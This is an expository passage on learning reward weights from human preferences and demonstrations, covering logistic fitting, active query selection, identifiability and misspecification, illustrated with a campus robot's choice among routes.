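For the difficult pandemic reward, EARS reached 0.73 when 2,000 noisy labels came from the true reward instead of a language model. This suggests that poor labels were a bigger problem there than poor factors. But the 0.73 is probably too high, because the researchers had to translate the true reward into one that could judge imagined outcomes, and they fitted that translation to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories later used for scoring. No people labelled the pairs, so the experiments don't show whether someone can make sense of an imagined outcome that could never happen.

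### Fitting noisy answers by logistic regression

Once people make mistakes, the cuts give way to probabilities. Let Δ_n be the totals of the option chosen in answer n minus the totals of the one rejected, and write u = βw as before. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood of the answers is

J(u) = Σ_n log σ(u·Δ_n), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

This is logistic regression with factor differences as inputs and the extra condition u ≥ 0. It has no intercept, because swapping the two options must swap their probabilities. As with demonstrations, any local maximum is a global one. The slope is

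Σ_n (1 − p_n)Δ_n,

where p_n is the probability that the model gives to answer n. An answer that the model already expected hardly changes the weights, and a surprising one changes them a lot.

With equal starting weights and β = 10, the routes tie, so p is 0.5, and the slope with respect to w for the answer "B over A" is (−2, 3.5, −1.5), as before. A multiplicative update with step size 0.1 multiplies the three weights by exp(−0.2) = 0.819, exp(0.35) = 1.419 and exp(−0.15) = 0.861. Dividing by the sum gives (0.264, 0.458, 0.278). The predicted probability that the user prefers B to A is now 79%. B also now scores higher than C, 0.628 to 0.610, although nobody has compared those two. If the user gives the same answer again, the factor 1 − p is only 0.21. If the user contradicts it, the factor is 0.79 and the weights move past their starting values, to about (0.37, 0.27, 0.36).

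With many answers, a good fit reproduces the rates at which the user chooses B over A (85%), C over A (73%) and B over C (67%). The user's mistakes are useful evidence, because the 33% of answers that favour C over B show that the two routes are close in value. If the user made no mistakes, the fit would go to the same extremes as it does for a demonstrator who never varies.

*EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for commercial writing, scores each text from 0 to 10 on several abilities. It fits the ability weights to pairwise preferences, requiring only that the weights be non-negative. After fitting, it divides the weights by their sum so that the final score is a weighted average between 0 and 10. This avoids the mistake of forcing the weights to sum to one during fitting while holding β at an arbitrary value.

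*Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, a two-page abstract by Liu, Kong and Zhang from the 2026 AAAI conference, does fit weights on the simplex. A language model writes the reward factors, called sub-rewards, and a robot arm first learns a policy for equal weights. The researchers then fit the weights to preference data and adapt the policy to them. Ordinary retraining may pass through policies that are worse than necessary on every factor, as route D was worse than a mixture of A and B. To prevent this, the researchers add a second term to each update that keeps the policy moving along the Pareto front. They alternate between fitting the weights and adapting the policy, so the weights can change if people's preferences do.

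The method was tested on four simulated manipulation tasks, with five runs each. On the two simpler tasks, opening a window and unlocking a door, it learned much faster than a method in which a language model writes the reward, and its final performance was close to that of a policy trained on an expert-designed reward. On a harder task, opening a cabinet, it did better than the policy trained on the expert's reward. None of the three baselines combines fitted simplex weights with ordinary retraining, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from staying near the Pareto front.

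### Choosing a question when answers are noisy

With noisy answers, the learner keeps a probability distribution over weights instead of a region, and a good question is one whose answer should change that distribution the most. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, compare two ways to measure this. The older one, volume removal, prefers questions whose answers the learner can't predict. The alternative, information gain, is

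(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known),

with both terms measured as entropy in bits. The subtraction removes uncertainty that comes from the person's own hesitation.

Suppose β = 10 and the designers have narrowed the weights to two equally likely candidates, the hurried designer's weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the true weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The percentages are the chances of the first-named route.

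| Question | Under (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Under (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A? | 17% | 85% | 0.4999 | 0.36 |
| C or A? | 31% | 73% | 0.4992 | 0.13 |
| B or C? | 31% | 67% | 0.4998 | 0.09 |
| B or B? | 50% | 50% | 0.5000 | 0 |

Volume removal gives its highest score to comparing route B with itself. Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing an option with itself is always among its best choices, because the user's answer is as unpredictable as possible, even though it provides no information about the weights. Information gain ranks this question last and picks the one on which the two candidates disagree most clearly, which is also easy for the user to answer.

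Choosing questions by information gain led to the weights faster in each of four simulated tasks, with 100 random users per task. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and object-tossing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order and rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the simulated tasks, allowing "about equal" as an answer reduced mistakes.

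The designers can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. They set a threshold in bits for each question, based on factors such as the user's time, and stop when no question is expected to provide more information than its threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the robot's designers would ask about A and B, or about A and C, but not about B and C.

Later systems vary what the questions show and what they are meant to find out. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) also changes the environment in which the options appear. In tests with 10 simulated users, its method reached the true reward within 15 rounds. The next best method sometimes failed to reach it, and took about 25 rounds when it succeeded. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each factor its own choice sharpness in each question, to represent how likely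 the person is to attend to it. If a user ignores energy when comparing two routes, the answer should not count as evidence about the weight on energy.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) questions the goal of learning the weights as precisely as possible. It asks clinicians to compare patients' outcomes, and picks the question that is most informative about the effect of a treatment across a target population, which is the final quantity of interest. In the robot example, a designer who only has to choose among A, B and C can stop asking for comparisons once B is clearly the best, even if the weight on energy is still uncertain. Using the reward on another campus would require more comparisons.

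### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons make up for each other's weaknesses. A demonstrator who always takes route B narrows the possible weights to about a third of the simplex, and one error-free answer to the made-up question about progress and clearance cuts this to 13%. With noisy data, the simplest way to combine the two is to add their log-likelihoods, each with its own β. Both log-likelihoods are concave in w, so their sum is too, and fitting non-negative weights remains a convex problem.

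Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form an initial belief about the weights, then refine it with comparisons. One demonstration and 10 comparisons were as informative as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 with a simulated robot arm. But three demonstrations with the arm were worse than one, because the arm is hard to control and several poor demonstrations concentrated the belief on the wrong weights.

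Their formula for the initial belief may add to this problem. It multiplies the prior by exp(β w·μ), where μ holds the demonstration's totals, and leaves out the maximum-entropy model's normalizing sum Z. Weights therefore gain probability if they give the demonstration a high reward, even when they give other behaviour a higher one. The clumsy expert, with totals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, would shift the belief towards progress, even though this expert makes no more progress than the slowest of the three routes.

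The researchers tested the combination with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each person trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged the arm to be better at the task when it was trained with questions, and they preferred training it that way. With demonstrations alone, the learned reward often put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm didn't reach for its goal when the obstacle was closer than before. But people didn't find the questions significantly easier than demonstrating, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Some questions were also hard to answer because the study used volume removal.

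Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before questions, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, while a question is better if the learner can tailor it to what it already knows. Their proof holds for a single question but is less secure for a series, because the method picks each question without planning ahead, which doesn't always produce the best series. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly.

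Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons to learn a formula for each value, such as comfort or sustainability, and demonstrations to learn how much weight each person gives it. They assume that nobody is opposed to any of the values. They learn the formulas from comparisons because demonstrations may show only which option is best, not how the others rank.

Their comparisons are also graded. The person gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one option is, and the log-odds of that number equal the difference in reward. Each answer therefore provides an equation, rather than the inequality an ordinary comparison would give. If the reward is linear in p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough in principle. In practice, they used 10,000 graded pairs per value in a firefighting simulation and 7,000 on the Shanghai road network. They recovered the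 road formulas almost perfectly, but did less well on the firefighting formulas, which follow more complicated rules. Few people could give thousands of such precise answers, and they suggest ratings on a short scale as a rough substitute.

### When people refuse to choose

Everything so far assumes that a person has already decided how to trade off the factors. But a user who sees routes A and B may say they can't be compared, because one is faster and the other is safer. Researchers usually discard such answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as evidence that the objectives conflict. Its model gives each option a separate utility for each objective and allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are about equal, or they are incomparable.

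Let δ_i be the difference in utility on objective i, S the sum of these differences, and D the square root of Σ(δ_i − δ̄)², where δ̄ is their average. D is large when the objectives pull in different directions. The four answers have the scores

S/2, −S/2, a, and ρD + b,

and the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The numbers a and b set how readily the person says "equal" or "incomparable", and ρ is the person's sensitivity to conflict.

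For the robot, let the three utilities be 3, 5 and 2 times the factor totals, in line with the true weights and β = 10. B's utilities minus A's are −1.2, 3.5 and −0.6, so S is 1.7 and D is 3.6. With ρ = 0.5, a = 0.5 and b = 0, the user calls the routes incomparable 58% of the time and about equal 16% of the time, prefers B 22% of the time and prefers A 4% of the time. Among the clear preferences, 85% favor B, the same share as in the Bradley–Terry model. If this model is right, an analyst who only wants one weight vector can discard the "incomparable" and "about equal" answers without biasing the fit, but doing so shrinks the data set and removes all evidence about which objectives conflict.

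The additional answers make the fitting harder because they remove the logistic fit's guarantee that every local optimum is global. If one option is better by t on one objective and worse by t on another, "incomparable" should be unlikely at t = 0, where the options are identical, and become likely as t grows large in either direction. The negative log-likelihood of that answer is then high in the middle and low on both sides. A convex function can't have this shape, because between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. Drago and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases has a convex negative log-likelihood.

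In their model, only the "incomparable" answers cause the trouble. Part of their error bound for a local optimum shrinks as data accumulate, but the rest is proportional to the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they can still find the global optimum by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave finding an efficient method for three as an open question.

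The problem may be mild in practice. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper, Bianconi fitted an early version of the model to 44,850 pairs of trajectories from a small grid world with three objectives. Ten runs ended with losses between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7, so the optimizer reached nearly the same minimum each time. Bianconi also tried a convex alternative in which the score for "incomparable" is a constant. When the simulated expert followed the early model, the alternative's predictions were about 16 times as far from the expert's as those of a correctly specified fit, because a constant score can't vary with conflict.

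Similar losses don't guarantee similar rewards, though. Drago and colleagues show that even unlimited, varied comparisons fully determine only the sum of the utilities. With two objectives and ρ fixed, the comparisons also determine the conflicts between the objectives, except for the conflicts' overall size and which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotated versions of the objectives predict the same answers. The rotations matter because the model learns the objectives as well as their weights. The robot's designers already know that each objective is a single factor, and a rotated objective would mix several. If they build that knowledge into the model and the true weights are all positive, only the unrotated version is left.

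## Which weights the data can determine

More data of the same kind will distinguish between weight vectors that fit equally well only because the sample is small, but not between those that would fit any amount of such data equally well. The weights are identifiable from one kind of data if designers who know the reward factors could determine them uniquely from an unlimited amount of it, perhaps up to a stated freedom such as scale.

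### Three routes leave a half-line of weights

The designers watch a user until they know the exact share of trips on each route, which is about 11% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C. They don't know β, so they look for the scaled weights u = βw. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the ratio of two shares equals the difference in scaled value:

log(share of B / share of A) = −0.4u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.3u₃ = 1.7

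log(share of C / share of A) = −0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₃ = 1.0.

Comparing B with C gives no new equation, because it is the difference between these two. Two equations in three unknowns leave a line of solutions:

u = (3, 5, 2) + t(0.23, 0.17, 0.09), for any number t.

Moving along the line adds 0.295t to the scaled value of every route, so the gaps between routes stay the same, and so do the shares. If the weights may be negative, t can take any value. The weights (−1.22, 1.88, 0.35), which fitted this user's comparisons perfectly at β = 1, are the point t = −18.4.

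Non-negative weights require t ≥ −13.04, where the weight on progress reaches zero. That leaves a half-line. Dividing each point by its sum gives the weights on the simplex:

| t | Implied β | Progress | Clearance | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13.04 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0 (the truth) | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Towards infinity | Towards infinity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

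The designers now know the weight on energy saved to within 0.05, but progress could count for nothing or for nearly half of the reward. The last row gives the weight vector under which all three routes tie, which was also the opponent's best choice in Syed and Schapire's game. As β grows, the gaps in value between routes must shrink to keep the shares the same, so the weights approach that vector.

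If the designers know that β is 10, the scaled weights must sum to 10, so t is zero and the weights are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Adding another option could also determine t. Suppose the campus opens route E, a flat, empty and very slow path with totals of 0 for progress, 1 for clearance and 1 for energy saved. Its scaled value is 7 + 0.26t, while B's is 6.6 + 0.295t, so the log-odds of E over B are 0.4 − 0.035t. If the user takes E on 47% of trips and B on 32%, the log-odds are 0.4, so t is again zero.

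A precise estimate takes a lot of data here because the coefficient 0.035 is small. After 1,000 trips with all four routes open, the estimate of the scaled weight on progress has a standard error of about 1.7, compared with a true value of 3. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 12,000 trips. Far fewer would be needed with a route whose totals made a larger difference to this equation.

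### What behaviour leaves open

In a task with many steps, a choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and an observer can't easily separate the two. The equations for maximum causal entropy IRL show how much freedom this leaves. Taking the logarithm of the policy and rearranging gives

u·φ(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Unlimited data determine the policy π, but V remains unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v of the state can take V's place. For each v, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. Two rewards r and r′ therefore give the same policy, at the same β and in the same environment, exactly when

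r(s, a) − r′(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v.

Cao and colleagues call such policies entropy-regularised, because the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining n are the values of v.

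Adding a term of this form to a reward is called reward shaping. Programmers use it to give a learning agent hints along the way. The agent receives v(s) when it leaves state s and loses γv(s′) for the state s′ it enters. Over a run, these terms cancel except for v at the starting state, which no later choice can change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The theorem adds that, for noisy policies in a fixed environment, no other change to the reward leaves the policy the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

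For rewards with known factors, the theorem becomes a test of weights. At a known β, the weight vectors w and w′ are indistinguishable exactly when

(w − w′)·φ(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, for some function v.

If β is unknown, the same test applies to the scaled weights. If the reward is unrestricted, the data leave one number per state undetermined, which can mean thousands of numbers. A reward that is a weighted sum of three factors has at most three undetermined directions, and often none, because a sum of so few factors can rarely reproduce the effect of shaping. When each trip is a single choice of route, v adds the same constant to every route, which is the freedom along the half-line.

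But an ordinary factor can fail the test. Suppose the engineer defines progress at each step as the distance left before the move minus γ times the expected distance left after it. This has the shaping form, with v equal to the remaining distance. The discounted total is the distance at the start, whatever path the robot takes to its destination. The weight on this factor could be 0 or 100 without changing anyone's behaviour, so demonstrations can't determine it. In the running example, progress totals differ between routes, so the engineer must have defined the factor some other way, such as by arrival time.

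An analyst can also check numerically which weights the data can determine, by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the fitted weights and looking for directions of zero curvature. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that two weight vectors give the same behaviour exactly when the loss has no curvature in the direction of their difference. For the three routes, the matrix is proportional to the covariance of the factor totals across the user's trips, and the loss has no curvature along (0.23, 0.17, 0.09).

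Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. They scale the error by curvature, so the guarantee does not cover errors in flat directions.

### Comparing kinds of data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare data sources by what each leaves undetermined about the reward. They treat a source as a function from rewards to data and group rewards that would produce the same data. A source with finer groups is less ambiguous. They also group rewards by use, so if the goal is to find an optimal policy, rewards with the same optimal policies belong together. A source's ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all rewards that would produce the same data also belong to the same group for that use.

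The table simplifies their results and leaves out the rewards of impossible steps. The last column applies each kind of data to routes A, B and C, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

| Unlimited data | Open for an unrestricted reward | Open for the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | 33% of the simplex |
| Noisy behaviour, β known | Shaping | Nothing |
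| Noisy behaviour, β unknown | Shaping and scale | The half-line |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least scale, and shaping with the same v at every start | 30% of the simplex |
| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over runs | Scale, and shaping with the same v at every start | The same range as the half-line |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs, β known | Shaping with the same v at every start | Nothing |
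| Noisy comparisons of all fragments of runs, β known | Nothing | Nothing |

Noisy comparisons narrow the possible weights more than error-free ones do because, as in the logistic fit, the rate of mistakes reveals the size of each difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise, and people may not make mistakes at logistic rates.

Lotteries provide information about the size of value differences even if the user makes no mistakes. For example, a user might choose between route C for certain and a random draw between A and B. The robot's user is indifferent when the draw gives B 59% of the time, because C's value lies 59% of the way from A's to B's. This determines the ratio of the gaps between the routes' values but not their common scale, so it leaves the same set of possible weights as noisy choices with an unknown β.

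Comparing fragments of a run also removes the ambiguity due to shaping, because a fragment can end before the later steps that cancel a shaping bonus, while a whole run always includes them. The comparisons in Skalse and colleagues' model include a single step against an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a reward of zero, so this comparison fixes the constant.

Combining two data sources reduces ambiguity if each one distinguishes between rewards that the other cannot. Within one environment, however, most common sources leave similar ambiguities.

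### Constants, signs and the meaning of a comparison

If the factors are known, noisy comparisons can't reveal a change δ in the scaled weights when δ·(μ_x − μ_y) = 0 for every pair x and y that people compare. They also can't determine a constant added to both rewards, because it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is unknown, they don't determine the scale of the weights either. Allowing for more kinds of judges or noise can create further ambiguities.

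Some judges may reliably choose the worse option. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each judge k a trust value α_k, which may be negative, and model the log-odds of an answer as α_k times the difference in reward. Flipping the signs of the reward and every trust value together leaves all the probabilities the same. They prove that, if judges share enough comparisons and the largest trust value has absolute value one, the data determine everything except this joint sign and a constant added to the reward. The sign matters because a robot trained with the wrong one would learn to prefer the worse options.

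The training procedure starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in all judges, so the first step follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable judges and one contrary judge, it found the correct sign of the reward in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the reward started at large random values. With one reliable judge and three contrary ones, it got the sign wrong every time.

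Requiring non-negative weights does not determine the sign for routes A, B and C. A judge who prefers B to C and C to A could be an honest person with the true weights, or a contrary person with weights of (0.85, 0, 0.15) who actually likes fast routes. Both are possible because none of the three routes dominates another. Comparing route A with the operator's run through the square determines the sign, because the run matches A except for worse clearance. The honest judge prefers A to the run about 62% of the time, while a contrary judge with non-negative weights would prefer A at most half the time.

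Other models let people disagree more about some outcomes than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models for language models in which each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, both learned. Under their normal noise, the chance of preferring response 1 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. The learned spread therefore has no fixed units.

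The remedy is to ask whether each response exceeds two fixed standards, or anchors, τ₁ < τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores that correspond to the two rates of success, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the robot's route needs a value of 0.4 to count as acceptable and 0.6 to count as good. If people call route C acceptable 97.1% of the time and good 46.0% of the time, the scores are 1.9 and −0.1. The standard deviation is 0.2/2 = 0.1 and the mean is 0.4 + 0.19 = 0.59, which is C's true value. The values chosen for the anchors, here 0.4 and 0.6, set the units. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so any errors in those labels affect the result.

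A deeper problem is that most methods assume people compare short clips by adding up the rewards within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

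Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the value of acting optimally from a state. The car heading for the wall ends in a state of very low value, so its regret is high.

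Even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward can fail to determine the best policy. If people make no mistakes, their answers reveal only how outcomes rank, which isn't enough to tell whether a gamble is worth taking. For example, suppose a coin toss either loses 10 or wins a prize. Winning ranks above zero, and zero above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the toss is better than a certain zero only if the prize is 11. If the clips contain only one step, the comparisons don't depend on the discount factor, so they can't reveal it.

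The remaining failure occurs in tasks that can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1 and the constant raises it to +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal. A similar problem can occur when a robot's reward includes a factor that counts time. That factor is the same for every five-second clip, so its weight doesn't affect the fit to a set of such clips. If the fit happens to return a weight of zero, the factor doesn't penalize the robot for taking longer.

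Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons always determine a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the discount factor is unknown, but they may not determine the weights themselves. Knox and colleagues also collected real preferences in a grid-world delivery task, and the regret model predicted them better than the summed-reward model did and led to better policies. However, V* depends on the weights, so fitting the regret model requires solving or approximating the decision process again whenever the weights change. Fitting the summed-reward model does not. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions when they see them.

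### A second discount factor, environment or expert

An analyst can separate immediate rewards from later ones by observing people who care about the same things but weigh the future differently. Suppose a user who takes the hill path at a junction loses e units of scaled reward to energy use now and gains c units from clearance one step later. The log-odds of taking the hill are γc − e. If a patient user with γ = 0.9 has log-odds of 1.7, then e = 1 and c = 3 fit, but so do e = 0.1 and c = 2. For an impatient user with γ = 0.5, the log-odds would be 0.5 under the first pair and 0.9 under the second, so that user's choices can distinguish the two pairs.

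Cao and colleagues prove the general result that the policies of two people with the same reward but different discount factors or environments determine that reward up to a constant, provided that the two situations differ enough. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and setting the two expressions equal gives linear equations for the two value functions. The situations differ enough if these equations determine the value functions up to constants.

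*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix, which is its number of independent columns. For two experts and n states, the linear equations are stacked in a matrix with 2n columns, one per state for each expert. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In a grid of 100 cells, changing either the randomness of movement or the discount factor between the experts was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

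If the d factors are known and linearly independent, the weights add d columns. The required rank is then 2n + d, or 2n + d − 1 if some combination of the factors is constant everywhere, in which case the data don't determine that constant. By the test of weights above, one expert is enough if β is known and no change in the weights has the shaping form.

Restricting the reward to known factors can help identify it in cases where adding more experts cannot. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the robot's actions don't affect. A bonus for every rainy day wouldn't change any choice, so no expert's behaviour can show whether the reward includes one. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such variables, demonstrations from any number of experts cannot fully identify an unrestricted reward.

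One example is a model of a firm whose productivity varies outside its control. The model has 400 states, so an unrestricted reward requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank was only 552. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment gave a rank of 803, exactly 2 × 400 + 3. With this restriction, two experts in environments with different variability were enough to determine all the weights. The true weight on investment was −1, so a non-negative fit would need the sign of the investment factor reversed.

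A deadline can also replace a second discount factor. Suppose the robot has to stop at six o'clock, its reward doesn't depend on the time, and the analyst knows the value of each final state. In the last step before six, the user's choices depend only on immediate rewards and those final values. Earlier choices also depend on rewards from later steps, so the analyst can use the change in choices over time to separate immediate rewards from future value. Cao and colleagues show that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if every state is reachable by the same time and the possible paths vary enough.

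This argument fails if the reward may change at any moment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that every time-dependent value function then gives a reward that fits the data. Its methods search for the fitting reward with the fewest changes over time, or for one that changes only through the weights on a set of features. These criteria select a reward for its simplicity, but the data don't confirm that it is the right one.

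To use these remedies, the analyst needs evidence that the experts share a reward and must know their discount factors. Otherwise, the analyst may mistake a difference in weights for a difference in patience. The calculation can also be unstable. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank, and near-dependence between columns magnifies sampling error, as in route E.

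### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these results assume that the analyst knows how rewards lead to choices. Learning that link from behaviour along with the weights makes the problem much harder. A user who takes route B most often might value clearance and choose well, like fast routes and reliably choose badly, or follow a habit unrelated to preferences. All three explanations can predict exactly the same trips, and requiring non-negative weights doesn't rule out any of them.

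Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when a program learns both the reward and the model of behaviour from one stream of actions, favouring the simplest combination still allows degenerate answers. Evidence about how people make mistakes has to come from elsewhere. For example, designers might watch people perform tasks whose goals are already known.

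In practice, analysts choose a simple model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate when the reward is unrestricted:

| Error in the model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Wrong β in a noisy-choice model | The learned reward still ranks all policies correctly |
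| Person makes different mistakes but takes the best action most often | The older junction model still gives the correct optimal policies |
| Wrong discount factor | No guarantee of the correct optimal policies |
| Wrong transition probabilities | No guarantee of the correct optimal policies |
| Any error in a model that assumes perfect choices | No guarantee of the correct optimal policies |

The first row holds because an unrestricted reward can be scaled up or down to correct for a wrong β. Non-negative weights that sum to one can't be rescaled this way, which is why holding β at 1 led to (0, 1, 0) earlier. The second row also requires a reward flexible enough to reproduce any choice probabilities. With many routes and only three weights, a fit usually can't match every route's probability, so it may not rank the user's favourite route first.

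A wrong discount factor can distort the fitted weights even when every other assumption is right. Suppose the analyst knows that the hill path uses one unit of the patient user's energy, but assumes that γ is 0.6 instead of 0.9. From the observed log-odds of 1.7, the analyst would infer that clearance is worth (1.7 + 1)/0.6 = 4.5 units, although the true figure is 3. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor per step, and tend to favour immediate rewards more strongly than that formula allows.

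The same thing happens if the analyst is wrong about which actions were possible. Suppose the hill path is closed on half the days and the analyst doesn't know. Route B's share of trips falls to 30% and C's rises to 51%. The analyst concludes that the user prefers C, and more data from the same mixture of days would only make that conclusion look more certain.

Skalse and Abate's guarantees fail for any error in the discount factor, however small. A shaping term with discount factor γ₁ does not affect the data, but in a model with discount factor γ₂ it equals harmless shaping plus an extra reward of (γ₂ − γ₁)E[v(s′)]. Since v can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between γ₁ and γ₂ can produce a large extra reward. Known reward factors reduce this problem, because the only functions v that matter are those whose effect some change in the weights can reproduce. If the data also determine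 the weights firmly, a slightly wrong discount factor usually gives slightly wrong weights.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

If the campus has only routes A, B and C, the designers can pick any weights on the half-line, because all of them rank B first and predict the same shares of trips. The designers would be wrong about how much progress matters, but the robot would still behave as it should.

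A new route may expose the error. Values are linear in the weights, so the designers only need to compare the new route with B at the two ends of the half-line, (0, 0.77, 0.23) and (0.47, 0.35, 0.18). Route D, the compromise with totals of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40, is worse than B at both ends and therefore everywhere in between. Route E is better than B by 0.24 at the first end and worse by 0.07 at the second, so the old data can't determine whether the robot should use E. Under the true weights it should, since E is worth 0.70 and B is worth 0.66.

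Rolland and colleagues give a general version of this check. Rewards inferred in two environments are guaranteed to produce the right noisy policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the possible rewards further. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with wind it could not control. The reward was not identifiable, but after four experts had faced different wind patterns, more experts did not narrow the possible rewards. A policy trained on the inferred reward was then optimal under wind patterns that none of the experts had faced.

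Chance events can also hide differences between rewards. The gated shortcut from earlier was worth 0.7 with the gate open and 0 with it shut, and each happened half the time. The user's choices depend only on the average, so they also fit values of 0.5 and 0.2. If the gate later stays open 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 0.63 under the first pair of values and 0.47 under the second. The safe route is worth 0.5, so the shortcut is now the better route only under the first pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when an unrestricted reward can depend on the outcome of each action, this ambiguity prevents any guarantee for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

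Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead keep every reward that fits and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set (*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). This is similar to Syed and Schapire's game, except that the opponent may use only weights that fit the data. The worst-case loss of the chosen action measures how poorly the data suit the decision.

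The robot's loss is the value of the best route minus the value of the route it takes. Its worst possible loss is 0.24 if it always takes B, 0.07 if it always takes E, and about 0.055 if it takes E on 77% of trips and B on the rest. The designers could also ask the user to compare B with E, which would settle the choice without determining all the weights. At β = 10 the user prefers E only 60% of the time, so the designers would need roughly 70 answers to be reasonably confident.

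## Low-rank weights: the factorisation, its ambiguity and recovery from demonstrations

The methods so far fit one weight vector at a time. But a campus has many robot users, and most will have made too few trips to determine a separate weight vector for each user. One person may also want different things at different moments. A low-rank model handles this by building all the weight vectors, or all the reward functions, from a few shared patterns.

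### Shared profiles and shared rewards

Put everyone's weights into a table W, with one row per person and one column per reward factor. For 1,000 people and 50 factors, W has 50,000 entries. A model of rank K writes it as a product of two thin tables,

W = AP,

where P holds K profiles, each a weight vector over the 50 factors, and A holds the amount of each profile that each person has. At K = 4, A has 4,000 entries and P has 200, for a total of 4,200. A new user adds four unknown numbers instead of 50.

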